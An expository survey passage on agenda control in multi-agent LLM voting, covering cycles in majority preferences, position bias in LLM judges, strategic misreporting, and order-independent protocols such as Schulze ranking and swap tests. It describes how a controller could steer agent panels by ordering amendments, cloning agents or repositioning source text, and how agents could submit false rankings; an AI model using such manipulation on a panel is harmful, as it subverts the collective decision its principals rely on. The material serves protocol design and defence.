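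A controller that can't win by reordering may be able to add voters instead. Bredereck and colleagues calculated how many extra votes it would take to elect the runner-up, the option that would win if the original winner dropped out. For amendments with up to eight options, the average was about 22 percent of the original electorate. On a panel of nine agents, that would be two or three extra agents. Adding agents is easier than recruiting people, because a program can copy an agent by changing one setting.

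### No direct measurement for AI agents

No published study appears to have measured how often AI agents' majority preferences over drafts form a cycle. The closest evidence comes from single models that compare texts in pairs. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that one judge can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4 does this often enough to undermine its verdicts, and an earlier attempt to fix the problem with six prompts had limited success. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that earlier work on cycles used one judge at a time rather than a panel.

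An agent that prefers draft A to B, B to C, and C to A lacks the consistent ranking that the theorems require. Whoever controls the agenda could lead such an agent from draft to draft without any disagreement among voters. Using several copies of the agent might not help, because if they share the same inconsistency, the majority's preferences form the same cycle.

Some of the inconsistency may shrink as models improve. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o was more consistent than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o also tended to favor whichever response came first in the prompt. In a vote on an amendment, that bias could favor the default if it is always listed first.

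A direct test could have five agents judge every pair among six drafts, with each pair shown in both orders. This would take only 150 judgments, though repeats would be needed to distinguish real cycles from run-to-run variation.

One simulation suggests that agents don't always cycle even when they have a reason to. In *LLM Economist* (2025), agents each year elected a planner who set their taxes. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other and kept the third about 25 percent worse off. The third could in principle have broken up the alliance by offering one of them a better deal. The simulation held elections between candidates and did not compare every pair of tax plans, so a cycle may have existed without anyone exploiting it.

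### Finding a winning order

If a cycle exists, a controller that knows the majority relation can find a winning order quickly. A draft can win a series of amendments if a chain of majority wins leads from it to every other draft. Bredereck and colleagues turned this condition, which Nicholas Miller had identified in 1977, into a fast method for an odd number of voters:

1. For every pair of drafts, record which one a majority prefers.
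2. Find the top group, the smallest set of drafts that all beat every draft outside it. If the controller's favorite isn't in this group, no order can make it win.
3. Arrange the top group in a circle in which each draft beats the next. Such a circle always exists if the group has more than one draft.
4. Go around the circle backward, ending with the favorite. Each draft then beats the one before it. Drafts outside the top group can go anywhere in the order because they lose to every draft in it.

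In the earlier four-draft example, w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w. Reversing this order so that w comes last gives z, y, x, w, the sequence that led myopic voters to choose w.

The number of steps grows in proportion to nm² + m³, where n is now the number of voters and m the number of drafts. With five agents and 20 drafts, that is about 10,000 steps, while the number of possible orders is more than two quintillion. Collecting the preferences takes longer than the calculation. The controller needs five judgments for each of the 190 pairs of drafts, or 950 in total, and can get them by questioning the agents or copies of them.

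The problem becomes harder when the controller knows only parts of the rankings. Bredereck and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given draft could still win is NP-complete, both for amendments and when the first approved draft is final, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This is true even if the order is already fixed. Deciding whether a draft is certain to win is similarly hard for amendments, but easy when the first approved draft is final.

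These results offer little protection to a small panel. Three agents can rank four drafts in only 13,824 ways, and a computer can check every order for each of them. The proofs also concern exact answers in the worst case. A controller may be satisfied with an order that works nine times out of ten, and it can look for one by simulating the agents.

### Whether agents vote by their preferences

AI agents can vote reliably as instructed, at least when the choice is simple. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Fuad Ali, 2026), three agents running on the same model each represented a different group and were instructed to get that group the best payoff. One agent proposed a single plan, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each group got a known fallback payoff.

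In 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, a plan needed all three votes to pass. The proposer made two offers in each game, under slightly different conditions. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. In 12 separate games with GPT-4.1, two of the three voters were enough to pass a plan, and 15 of 24 votes led to a change, always at one group's expense. McKelvey's path depends on such votes, in which two voters gain and the third loses.

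The proposers were less skilled than the controllers in the theorems. In one game, the fallback payoffs were 41 for the proposer and 42 for each of the others. The proposer offered a plan worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second agent vetoed, so the proposer got 41. It could have offered a plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which would have given all three agents more than the fallback. A controller that predicted the votes would have chosen the plan with the highest payoff for itself among those that all three would accept. The Qwen proposer chose that plan in 2 of the 60 games. When it could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, it did so in 14.

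Ali's voters saw their own payoffs for the plan and the fallback side by side. Agents voting on a memo have to judge which version better serves their instructions, and may do so less consistently.

### Whether agents look ahead

Each of Ali's games ended after one vote, so myopic and foresighted agents would have voted the same way. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of strategic voting, also leaves open whether agents look ahead. It tests whether a model can get a better result by misreporting its preferences. The model receives its own ranking of three to five candidates, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program then tries every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120, and records which would have led to a better outcome than an honest ballot.

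The benchmark has 600 elections under five voting rules. A dishonest ballot can help the voter in only half of them. Each prompt includes one of four instructions: vote honestly, vote strategically, remember that honesty matters in collective decisions, or act as an expert in voting theory. The full plan is to collect 9,600 responses from four models.

The paper reports no results for language models, so nobody can yet say from it how often they find a profitable vote or try to cheat when cheating can't help. It gives only reference points:

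| Voter | Finds a profitable ballot when one exists | Votes dishonestly when no ballot would help |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0% | 0% |
| Picks a valid ballot at random | 22% | 93% |
| Perfect strategist | 100% | 0% |

A model that finds a profitable ballot 20 percent of the time would therefore be doing slightly worse than chance.

In the benchmark, the other ballots are known and only one count remains, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model anticipates later amendments. A foresighted voter has to predict later votes, as agent 1 did when it gave up "release now" in the first vote on the software memos.

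Researchers could turn that example into a test by giving an agent the ranking of agent 1, telling it the other rankings and the order of the votes, and seeing whether it votes for "release now" or "small group first". No one appears to have run this experiment on language models. The result might depend on the prompt, since an agent that can reason backward may not do so when asked only which draft it prefers.

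Related evidence suggests that agents exploit simple rules more successfully than complex ones. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested procedures that pair participants according to their stated preferences. Under the simpler Boston mechanism, agents that misreported their preferences got better partners. Under the more complex EADA mechanism, misreporting often backfired, even when a profitable lie existed. If the same holds for amendments, some agents would try to look ahead but make mistakes, and neither the myopic nor the foresighted model describes that behavior.

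### Whether preferences stay fixed

The theorems assume that agents never persuade each other to change their rankings. In the original example of the software memos, the cycle disappears if agent 2's argument persuades agent 3 to swap its last two choices. A controller that planned its order around the old rankings would then get "small group first", no matter which memo it wanted. Persuasion could also create a cycle where none existed.

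Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, studied how opinions move during a discussion. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, each giving probabilities for its top five of 42 possible diseases. In each of five further rounds, every agent saw its own previous answer and one neighbor's, then revised. The researchers ran ten cases three times on each of three models (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b), for 90 discussions in total.

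If agents only averaged their opinions, no probability could rise above the highest one that any agent started with. But in one discussion among Llama agents, the probability of COVID, the correct answer, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's initial estimate. Pokharel and Dantu explain such movements with a hidden "anchor", a belief that keeps pulling an agent regardless of what its neighbor says. If x is the agent's current probability for a disease, y its neighbor's and b the anchor, the next value is

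x + α(y − x) + β(b − x).

α is the strength of the neighbor's pull, and β is the strength of the anchor's pull. For example, if the two agents' opinions x and y are both 0.60, the anchor b is 0.95 and β is 0.34, the next value is about 0.72, even though the agents already agreed. The anchor acts like an editor's ideal when the editor moves a draft a fraction of the way toward it, except that the agent is revising its own opinion.

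The anchors would be useful to a controller if they could predict opinions in a new discussion. Pokharel and Dantu fitted the model to two discussions of each case and used it to predict the changes in the third. For Llama, it explained 44 percent of the variation, compared with about 5 percent for models without a hidden anchor. For Qwen, it did no better than those models. For gpt-oss, its predictions were worse than assuming the average change every time.

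The evidence for hidden anchors therefore rests mainly on one model and one task, as Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge. They also inferred the anchors from the agents' stated probabilities rather than finding them inside the models. The discussions still show that an agent's opening answer can be a poor guide to its later one. The probability of the correct disease rose more than 10 percentage points above the highest initial estimate in 77 percent of Llama's discussions and in about a quarter of the discussions with the other two models.

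### Agents with fixed positions

Some systems prevent persuasion by design. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, each lawmaker agent bases its position on a Swiss lawmaker's speeches, documents and votes from 2003 to 2023, and keeps that position through all five rounds of rating the mediator's statements. This nearly meets the theorems' assumption of fixed preferences, although ratings can still vary between runs.

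The study tested 12 legislative projects. The resulting statements often covered more of the views within a party than the party's official communications did, mainly for left-wing and centrist parties. But the agents rated all the candidate statements together, so the theorems about head-to-head votes don't apply directly.

Role instructions can also keep agents focused on particular interests. *PoliticalSim* (2026) simulates a legislature with four different models. More than 60 percent of its legislator agents cited constituency interests, local industries and employment as important reasons for their votes, while only 1 to 2 percent of the explanations mentioned the national or public interest. These stated reasons may not be the real causes of the votes, but agents that defend different constituencies are more likely than agents with a common goal to disagree in ways that produce cycles.

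### Agents that amend shared rules

The experiment by Niranjani and colleagues, in which six agents wrote the rules of their own society, comes closest to the amendment procedure in the theorems. The agents voted without debating first, so they had little opportunity to persuade one another within a round. But they all ran on GPT-OSS-120B, and when voting they were asked whether an amendment would improve the society's "stability and cooperation", not whether it would benefit them individually. Copies of one model judging the same goal are less likely to form a cycle than agents with conflicting goals.

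The agents also considered a narrow range of proposals. Of 30 runs, 29 ended with rules that imposed administrative penalties, such as a smaller share of resources for agents that contributed too little. No agent proposed that members give up some of their own resources to punish one another, although a separate search program found such a rule for one of the games. These agents could vote only on what one of them had proposed, whereas the controller in McKelvey's theorem can propose any draft.

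The voters also changed, whereas the theorems assume the same voters throughout. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent with the worst record, leaving fewer agents to vote on later amendments. If an early rule affects who survives, it can also affect which later rules pass.

Niranjani and colleagues did not vary the order of the amendments, so their experiment doesn't show whether a controller could have changed the rules by doing so. Because all the proposals in a round shared one ballot, a controller could have changed the order only by moving a proposal to another round.

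### Matching the theorems to protocols

Agents need to know the agenda and the other agents' preferences to look ahead, so the information available to them is often a better guide to which theorem applies than their capability.

| Protocol | Closest theoretical result | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see only the default and the next proposal | McKelvey's theorem for myopic voters | Whether the agents' majority preferences form a cycle |
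| Agents know one another's rankings and a fixed list of amendments | The two-vote limit for foresighted voters | Whether agents look ahead without instructions to do so |
| One agent makes every proposal, and all know the rankings and the number of rounds | The adaptive controller | Whether the proposer and voters can predict later votes |
| Agents read one another's arguments between votes | None directly, because rankings can change | How far and how predictably opinions move |
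| A mediator writes candidates and agents rate them | None of the theorems about one-to-one votes | How much the mediator's choice of candidates limits the result |
| Agents rewrite the draft in turn without voting | None, because no majority can reject an edit | How much of each edit later agents keep |

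## Protocols that make the result independent of order

To prevent the controller from influencing the result through the sequence, a designer must ensure that no agent sees another's work before finishing its own, and that the rule for combining the results ignores the order in which they arrive. If three agents produce d₁, d₂ and d₃, the combining rule F must satisfy F(d₁, d₂, d₃) = F(d₃, d₁, d₂), and likewise for every other order. Counting votes, averaging and taking a minimum all meet this condition, but pasting the drafts together doesn't.

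Neither independent work nor a rule that ignores order is enough alone. If agents work independently but ties go to whoever answered first, the order decides every tie. If the rule only counts votes but agents see earlier votes, the order can change how they vote. When both requirements hold, reordering the agents doesn't change the probability of any result, though two runs can still differ by chance.

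### Independent answers and a vote

The simplest such protocol has every agent answer alone and adopts the most common answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared it with nine versions of debate, using five agents and seven tests that included arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and its second and fourth rows leave out the arithmetic test.

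| Model and tests | One agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | 70.5 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, all seven | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, without arithmetic | 60.2 | 67.4 | 69.7 |

With Qwen, the vote led only because of arithmetic, where it scored 99 percent and the debate with the best overall average scored 76 percent. The two did about equally well on the other tests. With Llama, the vote led with or without the arithmetic test.

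Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent keeps a running count of the answers it reads. Suppose an agent's counts are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. It then reads five answers from identical agents. On average, three are right, which brings its counts to 6 and 4, so it still gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. Some debates move toward the right answer and others away from it, but the average doesn't change. The model assumes that a correct argument is no more persuasive than an incorrect one, which a supporter of debate would reject.

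To estimate what agents lose when they can't correct one another, the researchers ran a debate in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it from then on. Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6 percent, nearly seven points above the plain vote. No real protocol can lock in right answers this way, because doing so requires knowing them. A practical substitute, in which agents lean toward the previous round's majority, scored about 76 percent, slightly below the vote.

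Correction may help more when agents know different things. When the researchers gave the Qwen agents roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer, debate scored 84.2 percent on the medical questions and the vote scored 82.4. On grade-school math, with a different set of roles, the vote scored 93.7 percent and debate 89.0. These models are small by current standards, but the vote also matched or slightly beat debate on both tests the researchers ran with the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

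Independent first drafts can help even if agents talk afterward. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, had three agents running on Llama 3 8B take turns discussing questions, and varied only how they reached a decision. On murder mysteries, voting scored 54.8 percent and consensus 28.4 percent, while consensus led by one to five points on tests of knowledge. Having every agent write its own solution before any discussion improved results by up to 3.3 percent, and longer discussions before the vote slightly lowered accuracy.

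This kind of vote works only when agents can give matching answers, such as "B", and two agents will hardly ever write the same memo. If agents produce whole drafts, they can vote on the recommendation alone, or the protocol needs another way to choose among the texts.

### A model as judge

Another model can pick the best draft, but it has to read the drafts in some order, as the judge did in the parallel arm of the credit-approval experiment. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judge models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to name a winner each time. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, swapping the summaries changed the winner in 24 to 53 percent of pairs.

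A judge that picked at random would change its winner half the time, so this rate alone can't separate bias from noise. The direction of the changes is more informative. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52 percent of pairs and the second in both orders for 1 percent. Random picks would give 25 percent for each. When the article came after the summaries, the same model chose the second summary in both orders for 25.5 percent of pairs and the first for 7.2 percent. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favored summary was the one next to the article. A controller could therefore choose which draft gets the advantage by moving the source material, without reordering the drafts.

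Judges differ greatly in how much the order of the texts affects their verdicts. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on responses containing advertising. Swapping the responses produced inconsistent verdicts 31 percent of the time on average, and 24 percent of the time for the most consistent judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no average preference for either position in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong preference for the second in Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 908 comparisons it counted as biased for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model chose the second text in both orders in 794 and the first text in both orders in one.

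The usual remedy is the swap test, in which the judge compares two drafts in both orders and a draft wins only if it wins both times. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the verdict on a pair no longer depends on order. The verdict can still be wrong, since a judge that always preferred the longer text would pass every swap test. Before Zarei and colleagues equalized the lengths, the longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons that had a winner.

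The test also leaves many pairs undecided. Zarei and colleagues reduced order-dependent verdicts by 44 to 65 percent by having judges analyze each summary in writing first and letting them declare a tie. But these judges mostly declared ties, and the same summary won in both orders in only 9 to 29 percent of comparisons. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 12 judgments for four drafts and 90 for ten. The wins can also form a cycle, although this happened in at most 1.7 percent of the consistently judged sets of three summaries.

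A judge can instead score each draft in a separate prompt. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the order in which the instructions list the possible scores and the criteria can still bias the result. If every draft gets the same instructions, this bias doesn't make the order of agents matter again, but it does give some influence to whoever writes the instructions.

### Ranking a common pool of drafts

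The agents can also do the judging themselves, by ranking all the drafts. The Schulze method, named after Markus Schulze, turns such rankings into a winner even when majorities run in a cycle. In the earlier four-draft example, z was "release now", w the same memo with an error, x "small group first" and y "postpone". Suppose nine agents now hold the three rankings from that example:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
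|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | z | w | x | y |
| 3 | x | y | z | w |
| 2 | y | z | w | x |

The method has four steps:

1. Count the votes for every pair. Here z beats w by 9 to 0, x beats y by 7 to 2, z and w each beat x by 6 to 3, and y beats both z and w by 5 to 4.
2. Look for chains of wins from one draft to another. A chain is as strong as its weakest win, measured by the number of votes for the winner.
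3. For each pair, compare the strongest chain in each direction. The draft with the stronger chain ranks higher.
4. Choose the draft that no other draft outranks.

Draft y beats z with five votes, but z beats x with six and x beats y with seven, which makes a chain of strength 6 from z to y. Because 6 is more than 5, z ranks above y. It also ranks above x, by 6 to 5, and above w, by 9 to 5, so z wins. If the same nine agents were myopic and voted on amendments to z in the order y, x, w, they would end up with w, the memo with the error. The Schulze method has no voting order to choose. It always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, because no chain of wins can lead to a draft that never loses.

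*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform that uses this method. Each agent interviews a person, writes an opinion on that person's behalf, ranks a pool of candidate statements and may add a statement of its own. The Schulze winner becomes the group's statement. There are no rounds, so agents can join at any time, and people can correct what their agents wrote. The platform recalculates the winner after every change.

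Continuous revision makes the result depend on order again. When a new statement arrives, earlier agents haven't ranked it, so the platform puts it in the middle of each of their rankings until they move it. A late statement can therefore lose to one that every earlier agent ranked first, even if they would all have preferred the late one. In principle, agents fix this the next time they run. But Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which suggests that late statements usually stay in the middle. Only 8 of 91 people had ever revised an opinion that their agent submitted.

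Low and colleagues also compared the platform's statements with those from nine other methods, in ten deliberations. Two judge models decided which statement better represented each agent's user, and only verdicts that passed a swap test counted. The platform's statements beat those from a single call to a language model in 62 percent of these verdicts with one judge and 93 percent with the other. But the platform's statements were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them, while statements from a single call that asked for specifics scored 3.9 and 2.9. Replacing the Schulze method with another way to combine the same rankings made little difference to either measure.

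### Voting paragraph by paragraph

*A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025) treats a document as an unordered set of paragraphs. Agents can propose a paragraph, approve or disapprove of one, or withdraw a vote. In the simplest version, a paragraph is included if its share of approvals reaches a threshold. In one simulation with a threshold of 70 percent, a paragraph with 12 approvals and 5 disapprovals was included, and one with 5 approvals and 4 disapprovals was not.

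When a protocol counts only each agent's latest vote on a paragraph, the order in which different agents vote doesn't affect the tally. But the document may never settle. Finanser and Talmon prove that no rule based only on the latest votes can guarantee stability if it can produce every possible document, because the agents could always withdraw all their votes and then vote for something else.

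Rules that do settle can make the order decisive again. One of them counts only the first seven actions, so an agent that acts seven times before anyone else writes the whole document. A gentler rule lowers each paragraph's score as actions accumulate. If s is the share of approvals, t the number of actions so far and α a constant, the score is

s × e^(−αt(1 − s)).

With α = 0.1 and a threshold of 50 percent, a paragraph with four approvals and one disapproval drops out at the 24th action, even if nobody has changed a vote on it. The result here depends on the number of actions, not their order. An agent could remove the paragraph by voting repeatedly on other ones.

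The votes may also depend on order. In the simulations with language models, a program picked agents at random to act one after another, and each saw the current document and vote counts before acting, so early votes could influence later ones. The order in which paragraphs appear on the screen or in the prompt may also affect votes, but these simulations did not isolate that effect. Kaesberg's thesis cites evidence that stronger models and assigned personas make votes more consistent, but the safest approach is to show each agent the paragraphs in a different order. When agents vote on each paragraph separately, they can also approve paragraphs that contradict each other, such as one that sets a release date and one that requires an audit first.

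### Building a statement token by token

All these methods choose among texts that someone has already written. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026) instead applies a fairness rule while generating the text, so it needs no preset list. Each agent is a language model prompted with one person's opinion. At every step, a base model suggests a few possible next tokens, and each agent's support for a token is the probability that the agent would have written it. An agent's score for a whole statement is the product of these probabilities.

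In Blair and Larson's example, one agent favors solar power and the other nuclear. A statement calling for investment in clean energy "with a diverse portfolio" scores 0.56 with the first agent and 0.63 with the second. "Go nuclear" scores 0.20 and 0.60. The rule picks the statement whose lowest score is highest, so it picks the diverse portfolio. A statement's lowest score doesn't depend on the order in which the agents are listed, so reordering them can't change the choice between these statements.

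A second version draws the statement by lottery, with the odds set to maximize the product of the agents' expected scores. This lottery is in the "ex-ante core", which means that no group of agents could do better with only its own share of the probability. For example, two agents out of five control 40 percent. If they assigned that 40 percent to statements of their choice and the other 60 percent added nothing to their scores, they couldn't make one of them better off than under the lottery without making the other worse off. Choosing a single statement without a lottery doesn't guarantee this.

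For single statements, Blair and Larson compared the Habermas Machine, in which a model writes group statements from people's opinions and a vote picks one, with two methods that search for the best text. They scored each statement by how unlikely it was according to the agent that gave it the lowest probability, so lower scores are better. Their best search averaged 2.87, a version of the Habermas Machine running on the same small model 9.67, and the original 15.69. The comparison favors their method because the search directly optimizes this score and the original machine's text came from a different model. The agents' scores also correlated only weakly with people's ratings of statements.

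The order of the agents can still affect the result through the base model, which receives all the opinions in a single prompt before suggesting tokens. If listing the opinions in a different order changes those suggestions, it can change the statement. One of the two searches considered only two tokens at each step. Blair and Larson criticize earlier systems for giving a language model a new form of agenda control, and their own method reduces that control without removing it.

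### What a controller can still decide

Once the order no longer matters, the choice of candidate drafts becomes more important. With the nine agents above, z wins when all four drafts are in the pool. Without x ("small group first"), y wins by beating each of the other two drafts 5 to 4. Whoever decides whether to include x therefore decides whether the software is released or postponed, although x loses either way. Letting every agent add drafts, as Habermolt does, stops a controller from keeping x out, but it also lets an agent add a draft just to change which of the others wins.

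Ties can also let order affect the result. With only one agent for each of the three rankings, as in the original example, the Schulze method rules out w but leaves x, y and z tied. A rule that keeps the existing draft selects z, and a rule that favors the earliest proposal brings back the order effect. Small panels tie often, and agreeable models can make ties more common. When Kaesberg and colleagues let agents approve as many answers as they liked, 59 percent of discussions ended without a decision, often because the agents approved everything.

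When agents can revise, the result can depend on when the process stops. A Habermolt deliberation has no automatic end, but its creator can close it, so a creator who watches the winner change can close it when they like the result. A deadline fixed in advance prevents this, as does a single round in which nobody sees the results until every agent has submitted its ranking.

### Misreported rankings

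Agents can also manipulate the result by submitting false rankings. In the nine-agent example, the three agents that prefer x get z, their third choice. If all three move y to the top of their rankings, y beats every other draft by 5 to 4, and they get their second choice instead. Three copies of one model with the same instructions might do this without communicating.

No ranking method completely avoids the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that take a ranking from each voter and name a single winner without using chance. Suppose voters may hold and submit any ranking, and at least three candidates can win. Then one of two things is true:

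- One voter is a dictator, meaning that the winner is always that voter's favorite among the candidates that can win.
- There is at least one combination of true rankings in which some voter can get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking while the others vote honestly.

The theorem guarantees that a profitable lie exists for some combination of rankings, but not that one is always available or easy to find. To find one, an agent usually needs to know roughly how the others will vote, and agents working independently don't have that information.

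Restricting the decision can remove any reason for agents to lie. A majority vote between only two drafts does this. So does picking the middle of the agents' reported ideals, if the drafts differ only along one scale, such as how cautious a memo is, and each agent likes drafts less the further they are from its ideal. If five agents report 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the result is 0.5. The agent at 0.8 would like a higher number, but reporting 1 would change nothing, and reporting less than 0.5 would move the result further from its ideal. The order of the agents doesn't affect the result either. With two or more dimensions, taking the middle value on each one gives agents no reason to lie only if an agent's ideal on one dimension never depends on the others.

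### Whether closing one channel opens another

In *No Way Out*, Anesi and Yu (2025) prove that protection against agenda control can make another kind of manipulation more attractive. In their model, a committee repeatedly chooses one of several policies through a series of majority votes, and learns about each policy by trying it. The choice is agenda-independent if changing the order or structure of the votes can never alter it, which requires a Condorcet winner at every stage, whatever the committee has learned. When the choice is agenda-independent, an interest group that can force its favorite policy through once can be sure that doing so won't backfire.

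Suppose the committee would choose policy B in the first period and A in the next two, but a group that favors A forces A through in the first period. Trying A changes only what members think of A. B was the Condorcet winner, so it still beats every other untried policy, and the second choice must be A or B. If it is A, the group already has two periods of A, as many as it would have had without interfering. If it is B, the committee has tried A and B once each, as it would have without interference, so it chooses A in the third period and the group again gets two periods of A.

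When the agenda matters, forcing a policy through can backfire. In a second example, a committee left alone tries one risky policy in the first period, then switches to another in the second and keeps it. If a group that favors the second policy forces it through in the first period, the committee learns different things, switches to a safe policy and never returns to the one the group wanted.

So removing agenda power opens another channel in this model, but only in a limited sense. The theorem proves that a group would benefit from forcing a choice, not that it could force one, and a committee with a manipulable agenda may be just as exposed to such groups. The theorem also applies only to repeated decisions with learning, such as when a team of agents picks a report template every week and sees how well each one works. It doesn't cover agents that write drafts in parallel and vote once.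 Anesi and Yu's committees are immune to agenda control because their members' preferences always produce a Condorcet winner, whereas the Schulze method removes the sequence of votes even when preferences form a cycle.

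## Protocols that keep an order but limit its controller

Agents that write in parallel can't build on one another's work. A designer who wants them to build on it can keep the sequence but limit what whoever controls the order gains from it. Each method works only under certain conditions and has its own drawbacks.

### Drawing the proposer at random

A protocol can draw a new proposer in each round instead of letting one party make every proposal. Gersbach and Valkanova (2026), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, analyzed this for drafts that vary along one scale, such as how cautious a memo is. The number of rounds is fixed, and a proposal replaces the default if it wins a majority. Preferences are single-peaked, meaning each agent likes a draft less the further it lies from that agent's ideal in either direction. The middle agent's ideal is then a Condorcet winner, and if the ideals are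 spread fairly symmetrically, the agents adopt it within two rounds.

Proposers choose the middle ideal because they want to avoid risk. Suppose three agents have ideals at 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the default is 0, and each agent's loss is the square of its distance from the final draft. There are two rounds, and the agent at 0 proposes first. If it leaves the default at 0, the next proposer can get its own ideal, so the final draft is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The first agent's average loss is then (0 + 0.25 + 0.81)/3, or about 0.35. If it proposes 0.5, that draft passes and nothing can replace it, so the agent's loss is certain to be 0.25. It therefore proposes 0.5, as either of the other agents would.

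Unevenly spaced ideals weaken this incentive. With ideals at 0, 0.8 and 1, the agent at 0 does better by keeping the default, with an average loss of 0.55 instead of 0.64. The committee then adopts the middle ideal in only seven of the nine equally likely draws. Extra rounds make that outcome more likely, because an extreme draft survives only while every proposer comes from the same extreme. Gersbach and Valkanova put the chance of adopting the middle ideal above 96.8 percent with six rounds, for any distribution that meets their conditions.

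The same drafts win whether voters are myopic or foresighted, but the proposers have to look ahead. If each proposer instead offers the best draft it can get passed immediately, the draft never moves away from the middle, because a majority would reject that, but it may not reach the middle. If ideals are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the default is 0, the draft is on average 0.17 from the middle after two rounds and 0.07 after six.

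The proof also assumes that there is an unlimited number of voters and that everyone knows how their ideals are distributed. On a small panel, a proposal can reveal something about where the middle lies, and Gersbach and Valkanova note that the exact result may then fail.

### Why a published schedule gives power

A random draw protects agents less if they learn the result early. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019) studied groups that divide a fixed prize in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*. Suppose five agents must divide 1,000 words of a shared report. One agent proposes a division, which needs three votes to pass. If it fails, another proposer gets a turn. If nobody can predict the next proposer and the agents are patient, the first proposer keeps about 600 words and gives 200 to each of two others. If a program announces every proposer one round in advance, the first proposer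 takes all 1,000.

An agent will accept a small share in return for its vote if it knows that it won't propose next. Let λ be the smallest share of the prize that any proposer keeps. The next proposer will keep at least λ, so the others can expect at most 1 − λ between them. The current proposer needs two of their votes. It can win them by giving up no more than δ(1 − λ), where δ is slightly below 1 because agents prefer words now to words later. It therefore keeps at least 1 − δ(1 − λ). This bound applies to every proposer, including the one that keeps λ, so λ ≥ 1 − δ(1 − λ), which is possible only if λ = 1.

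The result holds whenever agents know that enough members to pass a proposal will not get the next turn. Here that means three of the five, so a partial schedule can be enough. The result doesn't hold if the vote must be unanimous, because the proposer then has to satisfy everyone.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disclosing upcoming turns can concentrate power. But if the order is drawn at random and nobody can check the draw, the controller may secretly repeat it until it gets the order it wants. A protocol can avoid both problems by fixing the list of agents first, then deriving each draw from a public random number that is released only after the previous round ends. Anyone can then check a draw by recomputing it, but nobody can predict it before the number is released.

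### When a random order is only a lottery

If there is no Condorcet winner, drawing the order at random replaces the controller's choice with a lottery. With the original three software memos and myopic agents, a random order gives each memo a one-in-three chance. In the four-draft example, a random order of the three amendments leads to y half the time, x a third of the time and w a sixth of the time. So the committee can end up with w, which every voter ranks below the original, even though nobody chose the order.

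Random order also makes rewriting in turn fair only on average. If two editors with ideals 0 and 1 take turns moving the draft halfway toward their own ideal, it ends up at 1/3 or 2/3, depending on who goes last. Choosing the last editor by coin toss makes the average 1/2, but any actual draft is still at 1/3 or 2/3. Fairness on average may be worth little for a single important report.

### Running several orders

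A protocol can instead run several orders and flag any case where the results differ. Trying all six orders of three amendments takes 18 votes. If the agents are myopic and their preferences are stable, six votes are enough, one for each pair of the four drafts, because those votes determine the outcome of every order. This shortcut doesn't work when agents rewrite the draft. With four such agents, even a balanced set of four orders takes four times as many rewrites as a single run.

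Even runs that use the same order can disagree, so a flag doesn't prove that the order caused the disagreement. It is still useful, because a recommendation that changes by chance is no more reliable than one that changes with the order.

Someone then has to resolve the flagged cases. In the credit-approval experiment, comparing the strictest and most lenient orders for Llama 70B would have flagged at least 22 percent of applications. The protocol should specify in advance how to handle these cases, for example by sending them to a person. If the controller can choose among the conflicting results, the extra runs only give it more options.

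### One question at a time

Suppose five agents want a report to be 100, 200, 300, 500 and 900 words long, and each prefers lengths closer to its own choice. A length of 300 words then wins a majority vote against any other length. The agents that want 300, 500 and 900 words vote for it over anything shorter, and those that want 100, 200 and 300 vote for it over anything longer. This follows from the median voter theorem, which Duncan Black published in 1948. The average, 400 words, doesn't affect the result, and 300 would still win if the last agent wanted 9,000 words.

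The theorem requires single-peaked preferences. An agent that prefers both a one-page summary and a full report to anything in between violates that condition. When the condition holds, reordering the votes can't change the result as long as 300 words is one of the options put to a vote. The agent that prefers 300 words will propose it if given a turn.

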